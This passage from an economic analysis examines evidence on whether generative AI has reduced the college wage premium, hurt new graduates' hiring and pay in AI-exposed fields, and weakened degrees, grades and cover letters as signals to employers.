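The share of exposed workers going straight from one employer to another also fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, with no clear rise in long-term joblessness. People often get raises by changing jobs or threatening to, so employers can pay less when their workers have no better job to go to. Part of the fall in pay may therefore reflect weaker bargaining power, even if the workers produce as much as before.

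The size of the wage effect is uncertain. The main estimate from official data averages 4.6% over the years after ChatGPT. It weights occupations so that those more and less exposed to AI are otherwise similar. A different weighting formula gives roughly 6.8%, and without such weighting the estimate is about 1.3%. The effect in the official data also shrank from 6.7% in 2024 to 4.9% in 2025, though the effect on starting pay kept growing.

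In an earlier version of the paper, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025) described their results as "causal evidence", but the 2026 abstract mostly uses the weaker wording that exposure "is associated with" lower wages.

Payroll records conflict with these findings. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that employers have so far adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young workers, with little sign of lower base pay. Part of the conflict could be explained if new hires get worse offers while existing employees keep their salaries. But the official wage data also cover existing employees, so some of the conflict remains.

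### What else could have lowered the premium?

#### Raises for low-paid workers

Faster pay growth among low-paid workers is the most serious alternative explanation to AI. The tight labour market that Katz points to could have caused it, and higher minimum wages may also have contributed. Vogel's *The Race Between Education Technology and the Minimum Wage* finds that a higher minimum wage narrows the premium only slightly at first but much more over time, so increases from several years ago could still be having an effect.

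Pay raises for the lowest-paid workers could explain why AI seems to hurt junior employees most. Junior jobs with little AI exposure are often the worst paid, so if their pay rose, exposed junior jobs would look worse by comparison even if nothing about them had changed.

One of Azar and colleagues' checks weakens this objection. They compared firms and cities whose workers had the same broad occupation but a different mix of detailed jobs, some more exposed to AI than others. A general raise for cleaners or receptionists would cancel out in that comparison, yet the estimated effect of AI was larger than in the main analysis. However, the check relies on fairly small differences between detailed jobs, so it doesn't rule out the objection.

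Low-wage growth also doesn't explain why graduates' own real pay fell. Inflation might, because salaries often take time to catch up with prices.

#### The technology hiring slump

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and laid off many people around the time ChatGPT appeared. *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) concludes that new research strengthens the case that AI is contributing to graduates' difficulties, but doesn't rule out this reversal in hiring as an explanation.

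It is unlikely to explain the fall in the return to schooling, which was almost as large when Levy Yeyati and colleagues excluded computer and mathematical occupations. It could explain more of the wage results, because Azar and colleagues find the biggest effect in the information industry, about twice the effect in professional services. But the effect in finance is also substantial, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found no clear evidence of a significant drop in technology employment.

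#### Interest rates

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Studies could mistake the effects of higher rates for those of AI if AI-exposed jobs are also more sensitive to the economy, a concern that *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) calls central. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the risk of unemployment in exposed jobs started to rise in early 2022, which supports this concern.

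Annual wage data are too coarse to show whether AI has lowered the premium, because all of these comparisons start in 2022. If higher interest rates were about to lower the pay of workers exposed to AI, the drop would appear in 2023 and look like an effect of ChatGPT.

Azar and colleagues deal with part of the problem by comparing occupations within the same firm and year, so the result isn't distorted when a firm cuts spending because borrowing has become expensive. The firm might still cut its analysts' pay more than its receptionists' for reasons unrelated to AI. The comparison within detailed occupations also helps with this. Azar and colleagues also control for how easily people can do each job from home, since remote work spread through many of the same occupations, and this makes little difference to the result.

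#### A decline that was already under way

The premium had stopped growing years before ChatGPT, and some economists expected it to fall anyway. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland (2025) estimate that technology has favoured neither graduates nor other workers since 2000. They project that the premium will decline over the coming decades if this continues while the share of graduates grows. In Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo's model (*The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, 2026), the premium's rise also starts to reverse in the 2010s, because fewer new technologies were arriving.

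Four years of flat demand and 2% annual growth in supply would lower the premium by 4.9 log points if σ is 1.62, close to the recent fall of 5.1, but by only 1.3 if σ is 6. But a slow decline in demand doesn't explain why the premium stayed roughly flat until the pandemic and then fell quickly.

A change in who graduates is even less likely to explain such a fast drop. Careers last around forty years, so four years of new graduates make up about a tenth of working graduates. To lower the average skill of all working graduates by 1%, the new ones would have to be about 10% less skilled than the people they replaced.

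Together, these alternatives could explain the whole fall, but there is no firm estimate for any of them. It seems reasonable to attribute between a tenth and a third of the fall to AI. Low-wage growth and the older slowdown in demand probably explain more.

### Evidence from other countries

If AI is lowering the value of degrees, the same thing should eventually happen in other countries. The best test so far comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to administrative records. Many people used chatbots and their tasks changed, but their average earnings and hours didn't. Levy Yeyati and colleagues summarize the results as ruling out average effects larger than 1% in the period studied.

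This makes it harder to believe that AI was already cutting pay across exposed jobs everywhere. It doesn't rule out a lower return to schooling, because gains for some workers could offset losses for others. The Danish study also covers an early period, and AI systems have improved a lot since then.

The college premium can fall even while returns to skill rise, as happened in Brazil. Guanziroli, Jou and Rache (2026), in *Why is the College Premium Falling?*, find that returns to skill there rose by 24% over 16 years, but a growing share of graduates came from newer, lower-ranked universities, which pulled down the premium. Higher education expanded far more abruptly in Brazil than it has recently in the United States, so this probably explains less of the American fall.

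### What a degree still pays

A premium of 78% is still very large. Michigan Future, a think tank, reports that Americans aged 25 to 34 with at least a bachelor's degree had median earnings of $70,770 in 2024, about 76% more than the $40,270 median for those with only a high school diploma. Graduates would have earned some of that difference even without a degree.

If the premium kept falling as fast as it did between 2022 and 2026, it would return to its 1979 level of 51% in about 2039. There is no particular reason to expect a constant pace, and the premium could fall much faster if AI replaced graduates outright.

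The current average premium is also a poor guide to what today's students will earn over their lives. Deming (2025), cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, followed American workers as they aged and found that the premium grew from 27% at age 25 to 60% at 55, mainly because graduates moved into professional jobs where pay rises faster with experience. A student who graduates in 2026 will reach 55 in the 2050s, so most of the return to that degree depends on whether those jobs still exist and whether their pay still rises with experience.

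## What has happened to new graduates in fields exposed to AI?

Since late 2022, American graduates with the most AI-exposed majors have had more trouble finding a first job, and those who found one have earned less. Employers have also hired fewer people in their early twenties for occupations exposed to AI. But unemployment among recent graduates as a whole has not clearly risen, and part of the decline began before ChatGPT's release. AI has probably reduced hiring in some fields, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

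### Outcomes by college major

The best evidence about graduates themselves comes from *Graduating Into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper in which Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) linked graduation records to employment and earnings records and compared successive graduating classes. Hill points out that this approach follows graduates into whatever work they find, including the café jobs that a study of programmers or accountants would miss.

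The researchers scored each major's exposure to AI by averaging the exposure of the occupations its recent graduates entered before generative AI. If 60% of a major's graduates became programmers, with an exposure of 0.8, and 40% became teachers, with an exposure of 0.3, the major would score 0.6. The researchers then sorted the majors into ten groups by score. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) lists computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education among the least.

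The Census Bureau estimates that graduates in the most exposed group became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job in the first quarter after graduation. Among those who worked a full quarter, initial earnings fell by 13%, about as much as when people graduate into a large recession. The 13% excludes graduates without work, so the average loss across the whole group was larger.

Roughly half of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries, such as restaurants and retail. The other half came from lower earnings within industries. Earnings within an industry can fall even if employers don't cut the pay for any particular job, for example when a computer science graduate joins a software company's help desk instead of its development team.

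The losses shrink with time since graduation. Graduates who entered the labour market after ChatGPT's release also change jobs more often, which suggests that some took a poor first job and then moved to a better one. But those with the most exposed majors had not fully recovered by the end of the data, which cover graduating classes only through 2024.

Graduates who start in jobs that don't require a degree can remain in such jobs for years. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* (Gioino, 2026) cites an analysis by the Strada Institute and the Burning Glass Institute in which 52% of graduates worked in these jobs within a year of leaving college, and 45% did a decade later. Some of that 45% would probably have ended up there whatever their first job was. The problem is also much older than generative AI, since anyone observed ten years after college graduated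 before ChatGPT.

Two details make it harder to blame AI for the whole decline. Hill notes that the earnings of the most exposed group had already weakened before ChatGPT's release. *Graduation Disruption* (McClure, 2026), a mathematician's analysis of the same data, reports that employment fell for every major whose exposure was more than one standard deviation above average, but also for some less exposed majors, such as international studies.

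McClure also compared the majors' exposure with their graduates' actual pay and found that computing graduates still earn more than most others early in their careers. A 13% loss would reduce a starting salary of $80,000 to $69,600. That is a serious loss for someone who chose the major for the money, but $69,600 is still a good salary for a new graduate.

### The employment gap among young workers

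Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022. The August 2026 edition has data up to June.

Between 2022 and 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

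Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for all occupations. So the firms in the data were not getting rid of these occupations.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they fired more of them. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found something similar in government records, which classify workers by industry rather than occupation. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of the industry-and-state groups Tucker compared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

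The hiring rate in those industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate can recover while there are still fewer openings, because it divides hires by the number of people already employed. A firm that hires 30 people a year into a young workforce of 100 has the same hiring rate as one that hires 24 into a young workforce of 80.

#### How people use AI in those jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly use it as an assistant. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation. The effect shrank with age and nearly disappeared for workers over 40. Using AI as an assistant had no clear relationship with young people's employment and was associated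 with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

This pattern is stronger evidence of an AI effect than the 19% gap is. Higher interest rates could easily hurt office jobs more than cleaning jobs, but it is less obvious why they would hurt young people in the office jobs that AI automates. The comparison is still a correlation, and the tasks people hand over to Claude may be standardised ones that firms would have found easy to cut anyway.

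#### Young workers or young graduates?

The payroll study covers young workers with and without degrees, including customer support agents who have none, so its 19% figure is not an estimate for graduates alone. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, but exposure to AI made only a modest difference. In occupations where fewer than 30% have a degree, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones, and the gap extended to workers as old as 30.

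Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to 9 points when they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. In another sample of firms, the same comparison reduced the difference from 19 points to 6, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

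Whether to make this adjustment depends on why educated young workers are struggling. If AI mainly hurts jobs that need a degree because it is good at what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. But if pandemic school closures left young graduates less prepared, it correctly removes a problem that AI didn't cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two results as the ends of a range, which seems right because the payroll data can't show which explanation is correct.

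#### Does the gap exist outside ADP's clients?

In the American Community Survey, a large national survey, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 2.2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, and the true gap could be zero. In the payroll records, the gap was 13.2 points over a similar period.

The national survey and the payroll records agree closely about professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones, while the payroll records show the exposed jobs falling slightly behind.

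Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference. Young people who once would have joined one of the large private firms in ADP's sample may also have found office work elsewhere. The main sample includes only firms that existed throughout the period, so it misses hiring by start-ups. The gap in white-collar industries looks real, but applying the 19% figure to the whole economy would be a mistake, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn.

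### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, which they posted in January 2026 and revised in October, Frank and colleagues argue that conditions in exposed occupations began to worsen before ChatGPT's release. They used unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. Workers in exposed occupations normally face a much lower risk than other workers. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025, but exposed workers' risk levelled off soon after ChatGPT's release.

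The change also tracked interest rates. When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, exposed occupations seemed to suffer badly after ChatGPT's release. When they included interest rates, the extra effect after the release was no longer statistically detectable.

Unemployment insurance claims are a poor guide to how new graduates are doing, because many of them haven't had a job and so can't claim. They are also a poor way to detect a fall in hiring, because a firm that cancels its graduate intake creates no claims.

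In the second part of the study, which covers graduates, Frank and colleagues used more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that people who graduated in 2021 or later were less likely than earlier graduates to enter jobs highly exposed to AI. The gap opened before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so ChatGPT can't explain why the class of 2021 was already behind by then.

They also used university syllabi to measure how much of what students learned overlaps with what language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more overlap found their first jobs faster, and earned more if those jobs were in highly exposed occupations. Knowing this material could help the graduates who get hired even as employers hire fewer graduates, so these findings don't necessarily contradict the Census results. The analysis excludes graduates who found no job within three years, and the pay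 result covers only those who got into highly exposed occupations. The salaries are also estimates by the company that supplied the profiles.

#### Returning to normal, or something new?

In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs early in the pandemic, probably in part because office workers could work from home. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall returned it to its pre-pandemic level around November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the other 17 came later.

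The end of the pandemic boom can therefore explain the decline before ChatGPT, but not why it continued for more than three years afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked.

However, the gap could have widened even if its cause wasn't getting stronger. Everyone in the 22-to-25 age group is replaced within four years. If employers made a single, lasting cut to their hiring of young people, the number employed in that group would keep falling for several years as the larger groups hired earlier aged out of it. The widening shows that hiring hasn't recovered, which counts against a brief shock, but it could still be the delayed result of something that happened in 2022.

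The pace at which the shortfall grew isn't clear evidence of an AI effect either. It grew by about 0.5 percentage points a month up to July 2025 and about 0.4 a month over the next eleven months, even though AI systems became far more capable in those eleven months. Because the figures are rounded to whole percentages, the two rates could easily be the same.

The early part of the decline in hiring is the hardest to attribute to AI because it came so soon after ChatGPT's release. Tucker and the Census paper on majors both find an immediate change, but few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within a few months, and the first ChatGPT model could not do a junior programmer's job. Employers might have cut hiring because they expected better AI, but Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that casts doubt on this. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their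 estimates of how much work it could automate, but didn't change their hiring plans.

#### Other possible causes

Studies disagree about how much interest rates matter. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to them barely changes the payroll result, but the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affect software companies. Tucker estimates that interest rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment, which is more believable than none or nearly all of it.

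The slump in technology hiring can't be the whole explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they exclude technology firms or computer occupations. This also makes it unlikely that the main cause was a 2022 tax change that stopped firms from immediately deducting software development costs.

Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. Firms may prefer experienced people when nobody is in the office to train beginners, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with the payroll data and still found a link. The two teams used different records and definitions of a junior worker, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

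*AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, concludes that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can complete more efficiently than people. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence as a whole, particularly because employment fell most where people use AI to automate tasks. The claim that AI caused most of the decline since 2022 would be much harder to defend.

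### Why hasn't graduate unemployment risen?

If AI were keeping large numbers of graduates out of work, their unemployment rate should have jumped in summer 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a jump in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer enrolled in school.

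Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August, when a new class starts looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no significant increase. The group's unemployment rate also didn't rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree.

Official unemployment counts only people who have recently looked for work, so it can miss graduates who have given up searching. Fairlie and Wu therefore added graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't searching. This broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but again they found no significant increase in 2026.

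They chose 2026 because it may have been the first summer when enough firms used AI for its effects to show. But they compared it with the previous four years, and the Census and payroll studies find that the trouble began in late 2022 or early 2023. If things were already bad in 2024 and 2025, an equally bad summer in 2026 would look normal. They also left out people who were still enrolled, which excludes anyone who went to graduate school because they couldn't find a job.

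The Economic Policy Institute doubts that AI is driving the weak job market. It notes that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in exposed occupations. A general slowdown in hiring would explain this more simply. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research finds that unemployment is rising no faster among workers in the most exposed occupations than among those in the least exposed, which a general slowdown would also explain.

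This is a good argument that AI is not the main cause of youth unemployment. It is a weaker argument that AI has had no effect, because a slowdown could hurt everyone while AI does additional damage in a few fields.

The institute also notes that 85% of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly, but an occupation can grow while employing fewer young people. If a firm adds ten experienced accountants and hires five fewer beginners, accounting employment rises, but new graduates have a harder time getting in. The payroll records show this kind of split by age.

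### How the findings fit together

The results conflict less than the headlines do, because the studies measure different things. The table shows what happens to 100 hypothetical graduates with AI-exposed majors if fewer of them get AI-exposed jobs and the rest take jobs in shops and restaurants, while pay for each job stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In exposed jobs, paid $70,000 | 80 | 65 |
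| In shops and restaurants, paid $30,000 | 15 | 30 |
| Unemployed | 5 | 5 |
| **Unemployment rate** | **5%** | **5%** |
| **Average pay of those working** | **$63,700** | **$57,400** |

The number of graduates in exposed jobs falls by 19% and average pay falls by 10%, but unemployment doesn't change. Fairlie and Wu would find no harm to this class, while a study of earnings by major would show a serious loss.

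A large shift like this across all majors would raise underemployment, the share of graduates in jobs that don't require a degree. Gioino reports that 42% of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, and that their unemployment rate was 5.6%. But the Economic Policy Institute finds that underemployment has risen only slightly over the past three years and is lower than it was in 2017. So the damage so far must be limited to a minority of graduates or offset by improvements for others.

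Averages can hide an effect of that size. Suppose the most exposed majors produce a tenth of all graduates. Even if everyone who accounts for the Census paper's five-point drop were unemployed, the unemployment rate for the whole class would rise by only about half a percentage point, which the household survey might not detect. Smaller losses in other exposed majors would add to the total, but some of the graduates without jobs would be studying or freelancing rather than unemployed.

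The 19% shortfall combines an 11% fall in exposed jobs for young workers with growth in less exposed ones. Some of that growth may come from young people taking less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. If there are 100 young workers in each kind of job and five make that switch, the totals become 95 and 105, a shortfall of almost 10% even though nobody is out of work. At the firms in the payroll study, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

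### Why base pay has barely changed

Azar and colleagues found that pay fell in exposed occupations, particularly in junior positions, but they detected no change in employment. By contrast, the payroll study found that fewer young workers have exposed jobs, but that their base pay has followed about the same path as everyone else's.

In the payroll data, starting pay for young people had no clear relationship with AI exposure, which doesn't support the idea that employers are protecting existing salaries and offering newcomers less. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, whatever their age.

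The measure of pay may be part of the explanation. The payroll study tracks base pay, which excludes bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares. These are largest in many of the well-paid jobs most exposed to AI. If a software company keeps a $90,000 salary but cancels a $10,000 bonus, the employee loses 10% of their pay and the study shows no change.

Stricter selection could also hide a pay cut. A company that used to hire twenty juniors and now takes only the best ten would normally have to pay them more than the old average. If it offers the same salary as before, it is paying less for the same ability. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can compare starting salaries, but payroll records don't measure the applicants' ability.

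Stable base pay is easier to reconcile with the Census results because graduates who move into retail earn less even if no employer lowers a salary. Pay within an industry can also fall because graduates start in worse positions. Tucker found that earnings growth for early-career workers in the most exposed industries slowed only slightly, which is also close to the payroll result.

The conflict with Azar and colleagues is harder to resolve. Salaries usually adjust slowly, which could explain why base pay hasn't fallen yet, but not why other data already show a decline. Azar and colleagues use official data to estimate a decline of 1.3% to 6.8%, depending on how they weight occupations. At the lower end, the two studies would hardly disagree about pay.

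## Do employers and students still trust degrees?

Most employers still prefer graduates, and firms that stop requiring degrees mostly keep hiring the same kinds of people. American students are moving away from computer science but not from college. AI has clearly made tailored cover letters a weaker signal to employers, but researchers disagree about how much it has distorted college grades.

### Why degrees pay

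Economists have two main explanations for why employers pay graduates more. In the human capital account, college teaches skills that make people more productive. In the signalling account, finishing college shows employers an ability the graduate already had. A civil engineer plainly learned something useful at university. A history graduate who joins a bank probably learned little about banking, but the bank knows they can get through four years of hard reading and writing. Most degrees probably do some of both.

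It is hard to tell from wage data whether employers pay graduates more for skills they learned in college or for the evidence that a degree provides. If a graduate earns $40 an hour and would have earned $30 without college, the extra $10 would look the same in either case.

In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling, a degree can raise pay even if college teaches nothing. Suppose half of all workers are able and produce $40 an hour, while the other half produce $25, and employers can't tell them apart. If employers believe that only able people have degrees, they pay graduates $40 and everyone else $25, so a degree raises pay by $15 an hour. Suppose also that the tuition, time and effort needed to get one are equivalent to $10 an hour over a career for able people and $20 for the others, who have to study longer and retake more exams. Able people then gain $5 an hour by going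 to college, but the others would lose $5, so they don't go, and the employers' belief turns out to be correct.

The degree works as a signal only because it costs less able people more. AI that does coursework can shrink that difference.

| | Cost to able people | Cost to less able people | Less able people who get a degree | Graduate pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $10 | $20 | None | $40 |
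| AI does some coursework | $6 | $12 | A quarter | $37 |
| AI does all coursework | $2 | $2 | All | $32.50 |

When AI does some of the coursework, a degree costs a less able person $12 and raises their pay by $15, so some less able people enrol. This lowers the average productivity of graduates, and graduate pay falls to $37, where a degree raises a less able person's pay by only the $12 it costs them. When AI does all the coursework, everyone gets a degree, and employers pay everyone according to average productivity.

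Colleges can respond by making degrees harder. If doubling the work raised the cost of a degree from $6 to $12 for more able people and from $12 to $24 for less able people, the less able would stay away again. But if AI does all the coursework, adding more would cost both groups the same and wouldn't separate them. The college would have to add something that AI can't do for the student, such as a supervised exam.

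AI could also make a signal more informative. In Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the researcher Bo Cowgill argues that AI's effect on signals depends on the conditions. If able people get much more out of AI than others do, their work could stand out more than before.

### What happened to cover letters

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short online tasks. They used a language model to score how well each application fitted the job post, and counted near copies of an applicant's other letters as untailored.

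Before ChatGPT, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less. Good letters took effort, and when the same person spent longer on an application, it usually fitted the job better. People who spent more time were also more likely to do the job well if hired.

By 2024 the better letter was worth only about $15. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, the best-fitting ones tended to come from people who spent the least time on them. A good letter also no longer predicted that the job would go well.

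Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from cover letters. There, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These results come from a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT, and nobody has observed them in real hiring. They also depend on employers having little other information. In the model, everything else employers can see about applicants, including their ratings, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability.

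Real employers on the same site did turn to other information. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used 5.8 million applications to study the launch of the site's AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and hearing back fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, which makes sense because employers couldn't tell which ones these were. Employers relied more on applicants' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site. The study found no change in how often employers hired, what they paid or whether workers finished the job, although the data end only five months after the launch.

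Relying on reputation is hard on beginners. In Galdin and Silbert's later sample, 84% of applicants had never won a job on the site. A new graduate looking for a first job is in a similar position.

*Labor market signals* (2026) finds that AI improved the letters of weaker applicants most but didn't get them more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Once recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they put more value on good letters written by people.

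Before ChatGPT, people on Freelancer.com took about a minute and a half to write a cover letter. A degree should be harder to fake than that, because students have to get into college, stay for years and usually sit some exams. How well these requirements protect against faking depends on how colleges assess students.

### Do grades still mean anything?

If students hand in AI's work as their own, grades should rise most in courses where AI can do the assignments and nobody supervises the work. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, looked for this pattern in about 500,000 grades at a large public university in Texas. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A's rose by 13 percentage points more in courses made up entirely of writing and coding tasks than in courses with no such tasks.

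Few courses are that extreme. Writing and coding make up 24% of the tasks in the average course, which implies a rise of about 3 percentage points in the share of A's. The actual share rose from 44% to 48%.

The effect was concentrated in courses where homework counted for more than 30% of the grade. In courses that relied more on exams and in-class work, more writing and coding made no clear difference. This suggests AI was doing students' work, because students who had learned more should also have done better in exams. This is an inference, since Chirikov did not count how many students cheated.

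Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found less cause for concern in a study at the University of Michigan. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* compared courses by how much of the grade came from unsupervised work. Grades rose 0.01 to 0.07 points more in fully unsupervised courses than in fully supervised ones, on a four-point scale. The estimate depends on whether the pandemic's effects on grading had worn off by the time ChatGPT appeared. Chirikov's estimate on the same scale is 0.12, although the two studies define exposed courses differently. The researchers disagree more about whether the increases are worrying than about their size.

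The average grade matters less to employers than whether better students still get better grades. At Michigan before the pandemic, students who scored 100 points higher on the SAT averaged 0.21 grade points higher in the same course. This link has since weakened, but no more in courses with a lot of unsupervised work than in others. That is only partly reassuring, because the SAT measures ability before college, and a student who did well on it can still hand in essays written by ChatGPT and learn nothing about the subject.

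At Michigan, unsupervised work has made up between 50% and 63% of the grade in the median student's courses since ChatGPT's release, compared with half or less before the pandemic and nearly all of it in late 2020. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also cite a study of an Israeli university by Hausman and co-authors (2026), which found that grades rose slightly in courses with take-home assessment and that 40% of teachers had not changed their courses in response to AI. Princeton has gone further than most universities. Hoodline (2026) reports that its faculty voted in May 2026 to require supervision at all in-person exams.

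Grade inflation began long before generative AI, and it had already made it harder for employers to pick out the best Harvard students by their grades. Chirikov notes that A's rose from 24% of grades at Harvard in 2005 to 60% in 2025.

Who finishes the degree matters most in Spence's model. AI doesn't seem to have helped many more students finish so far, since neither American study found a clear change in failing grades, though the Israeli study did find fewer failures.

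### What employers use instead

Some large firms seem to care more than they used to about which college awarded a degree. An employer who no longer trusts applications or grades might respond this way, or might stop caring about degrees. In a survey of more than 150 companies by the research firm Veris Insights, 26% recruited from a short list of colleges in 2025, up from 17% in 2022 (Angelo, 2026, *‘Employers are increasingly turning to degree and GPA’ in hiring*). GE Appliances used to visit 45 to 50 colleges a year and now visits 15.

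Recruiters told Angelo that AI-written résumés look alike, which makes a well-known college more useful for telling applicants apart. They also mentioned the cost of travelling to campuses, the return to office work and less interest in diversity programmes, so AI is only one of several causes. The rise is also uncertain, because a nine-point difference could just about be due to chance if the 2022 survey was about the same size.

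The number of applications may matter as much as their quality. On Freelancer.com, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. British employers receive an average of 140 for each graduate vacancy (Tyler, 2026, *The application explosion*). An employer with that many to read needs a quick way to discard most of them, and a university's name is quick to check, even if it is a crude measure of ability.

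Employers can also set their own tests. *How employers are actually managing record applications*, from Britain's Institute of Student Employers, describes a firm that raised the pass mark for its first assessment after finding that applicants who scored high on it tended to do better later in the hiring process. But as with homework, a firm can't be sure that applicants did a take-home test themselves, so it may need to supervise them. Referrals avoid this problem because employees risk some embarrassment if a friend they recommend does the job badly. They also favour people who already know somebody at the firm.

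A capable student at an obscure college once had a chance to stand out with an excellent letter or perfect grades. If employers stop trusting letters and grades because of AI, the same student may need a degree from a famous college or a personal contact. AI would then have made hiring less meritocratic, even if it hadn't replaced any workers. A supervised test open to everyone would make hiring more meritocratic.

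### Do firms that drop degree requirements hire differently?

For years, companies have announced that they would hire for skills and stop requiring degrees. In *Skills-Based Hiring*, Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) used career histories to study what happened next in 11,300 roles at large firms that had removed a degree requirement since 2014.

When employers dropped the bachelor's degree requirement for a role, the share of people hired into it without a degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. Employers had dropped the requirement for just 3.6% of all roles, so the change affected fewer than 1 in 700 hires in 2023. About 45% of these firms changed their advertisements but not their hiring. Another 18% hired more people without degrees for a while and then went back to hiring as before.

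The likely reason is that managers still have to choose between applicants. If only one of two good candidates has a degree, a manager may see the graduate as the safer choice, even when the job advertisement doesn't require a degree.

Newer evidence is similar. *Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026) studied more than 1,000 large employers and found that dropping degree requirements raised the share of hires with certificates or other non-degree credentials by 2 percentage points. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 3.5, because many people without degrees don't have these credentials either.

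In a 2026 survey of 2,000 employers by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 23% said they had removed degree requirements from some roles in the past three years, but 76% said they prefer candidates with a bachelor's degree even when the job doesn't need one (Sánchez, 2026, *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College*). Only 54% said colleges produce graduates with the skills they need.

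Some employers must therefore prefer graduates while doubting what colleges teach. This is easier to explain if a degree is partly a signal, although employers may also think graduates learned something useful, just not enough. Either way, if employers ask for degrees in fewer advertisements, that is weak evidence that they have stopped wanting graduates.

### Are students avoiding exposed majors?

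*College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises an analysis of enrolment that Goldman Sachs published in June 2026. Goldman scored more than 180 majors by how easily AI could automate their recent graduates' jobs. In the 2025–26 academic year, computer science and computer programming each lost more than 10% of their students, while enrolment in healthcare and engineering grew by about 3% on average. Lichtenberg calls this the first statistically significant evidence that students are changing their choices because of AI.

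The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reached almost the opposite conclusion in *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*. It reported that enrolment in the degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017.

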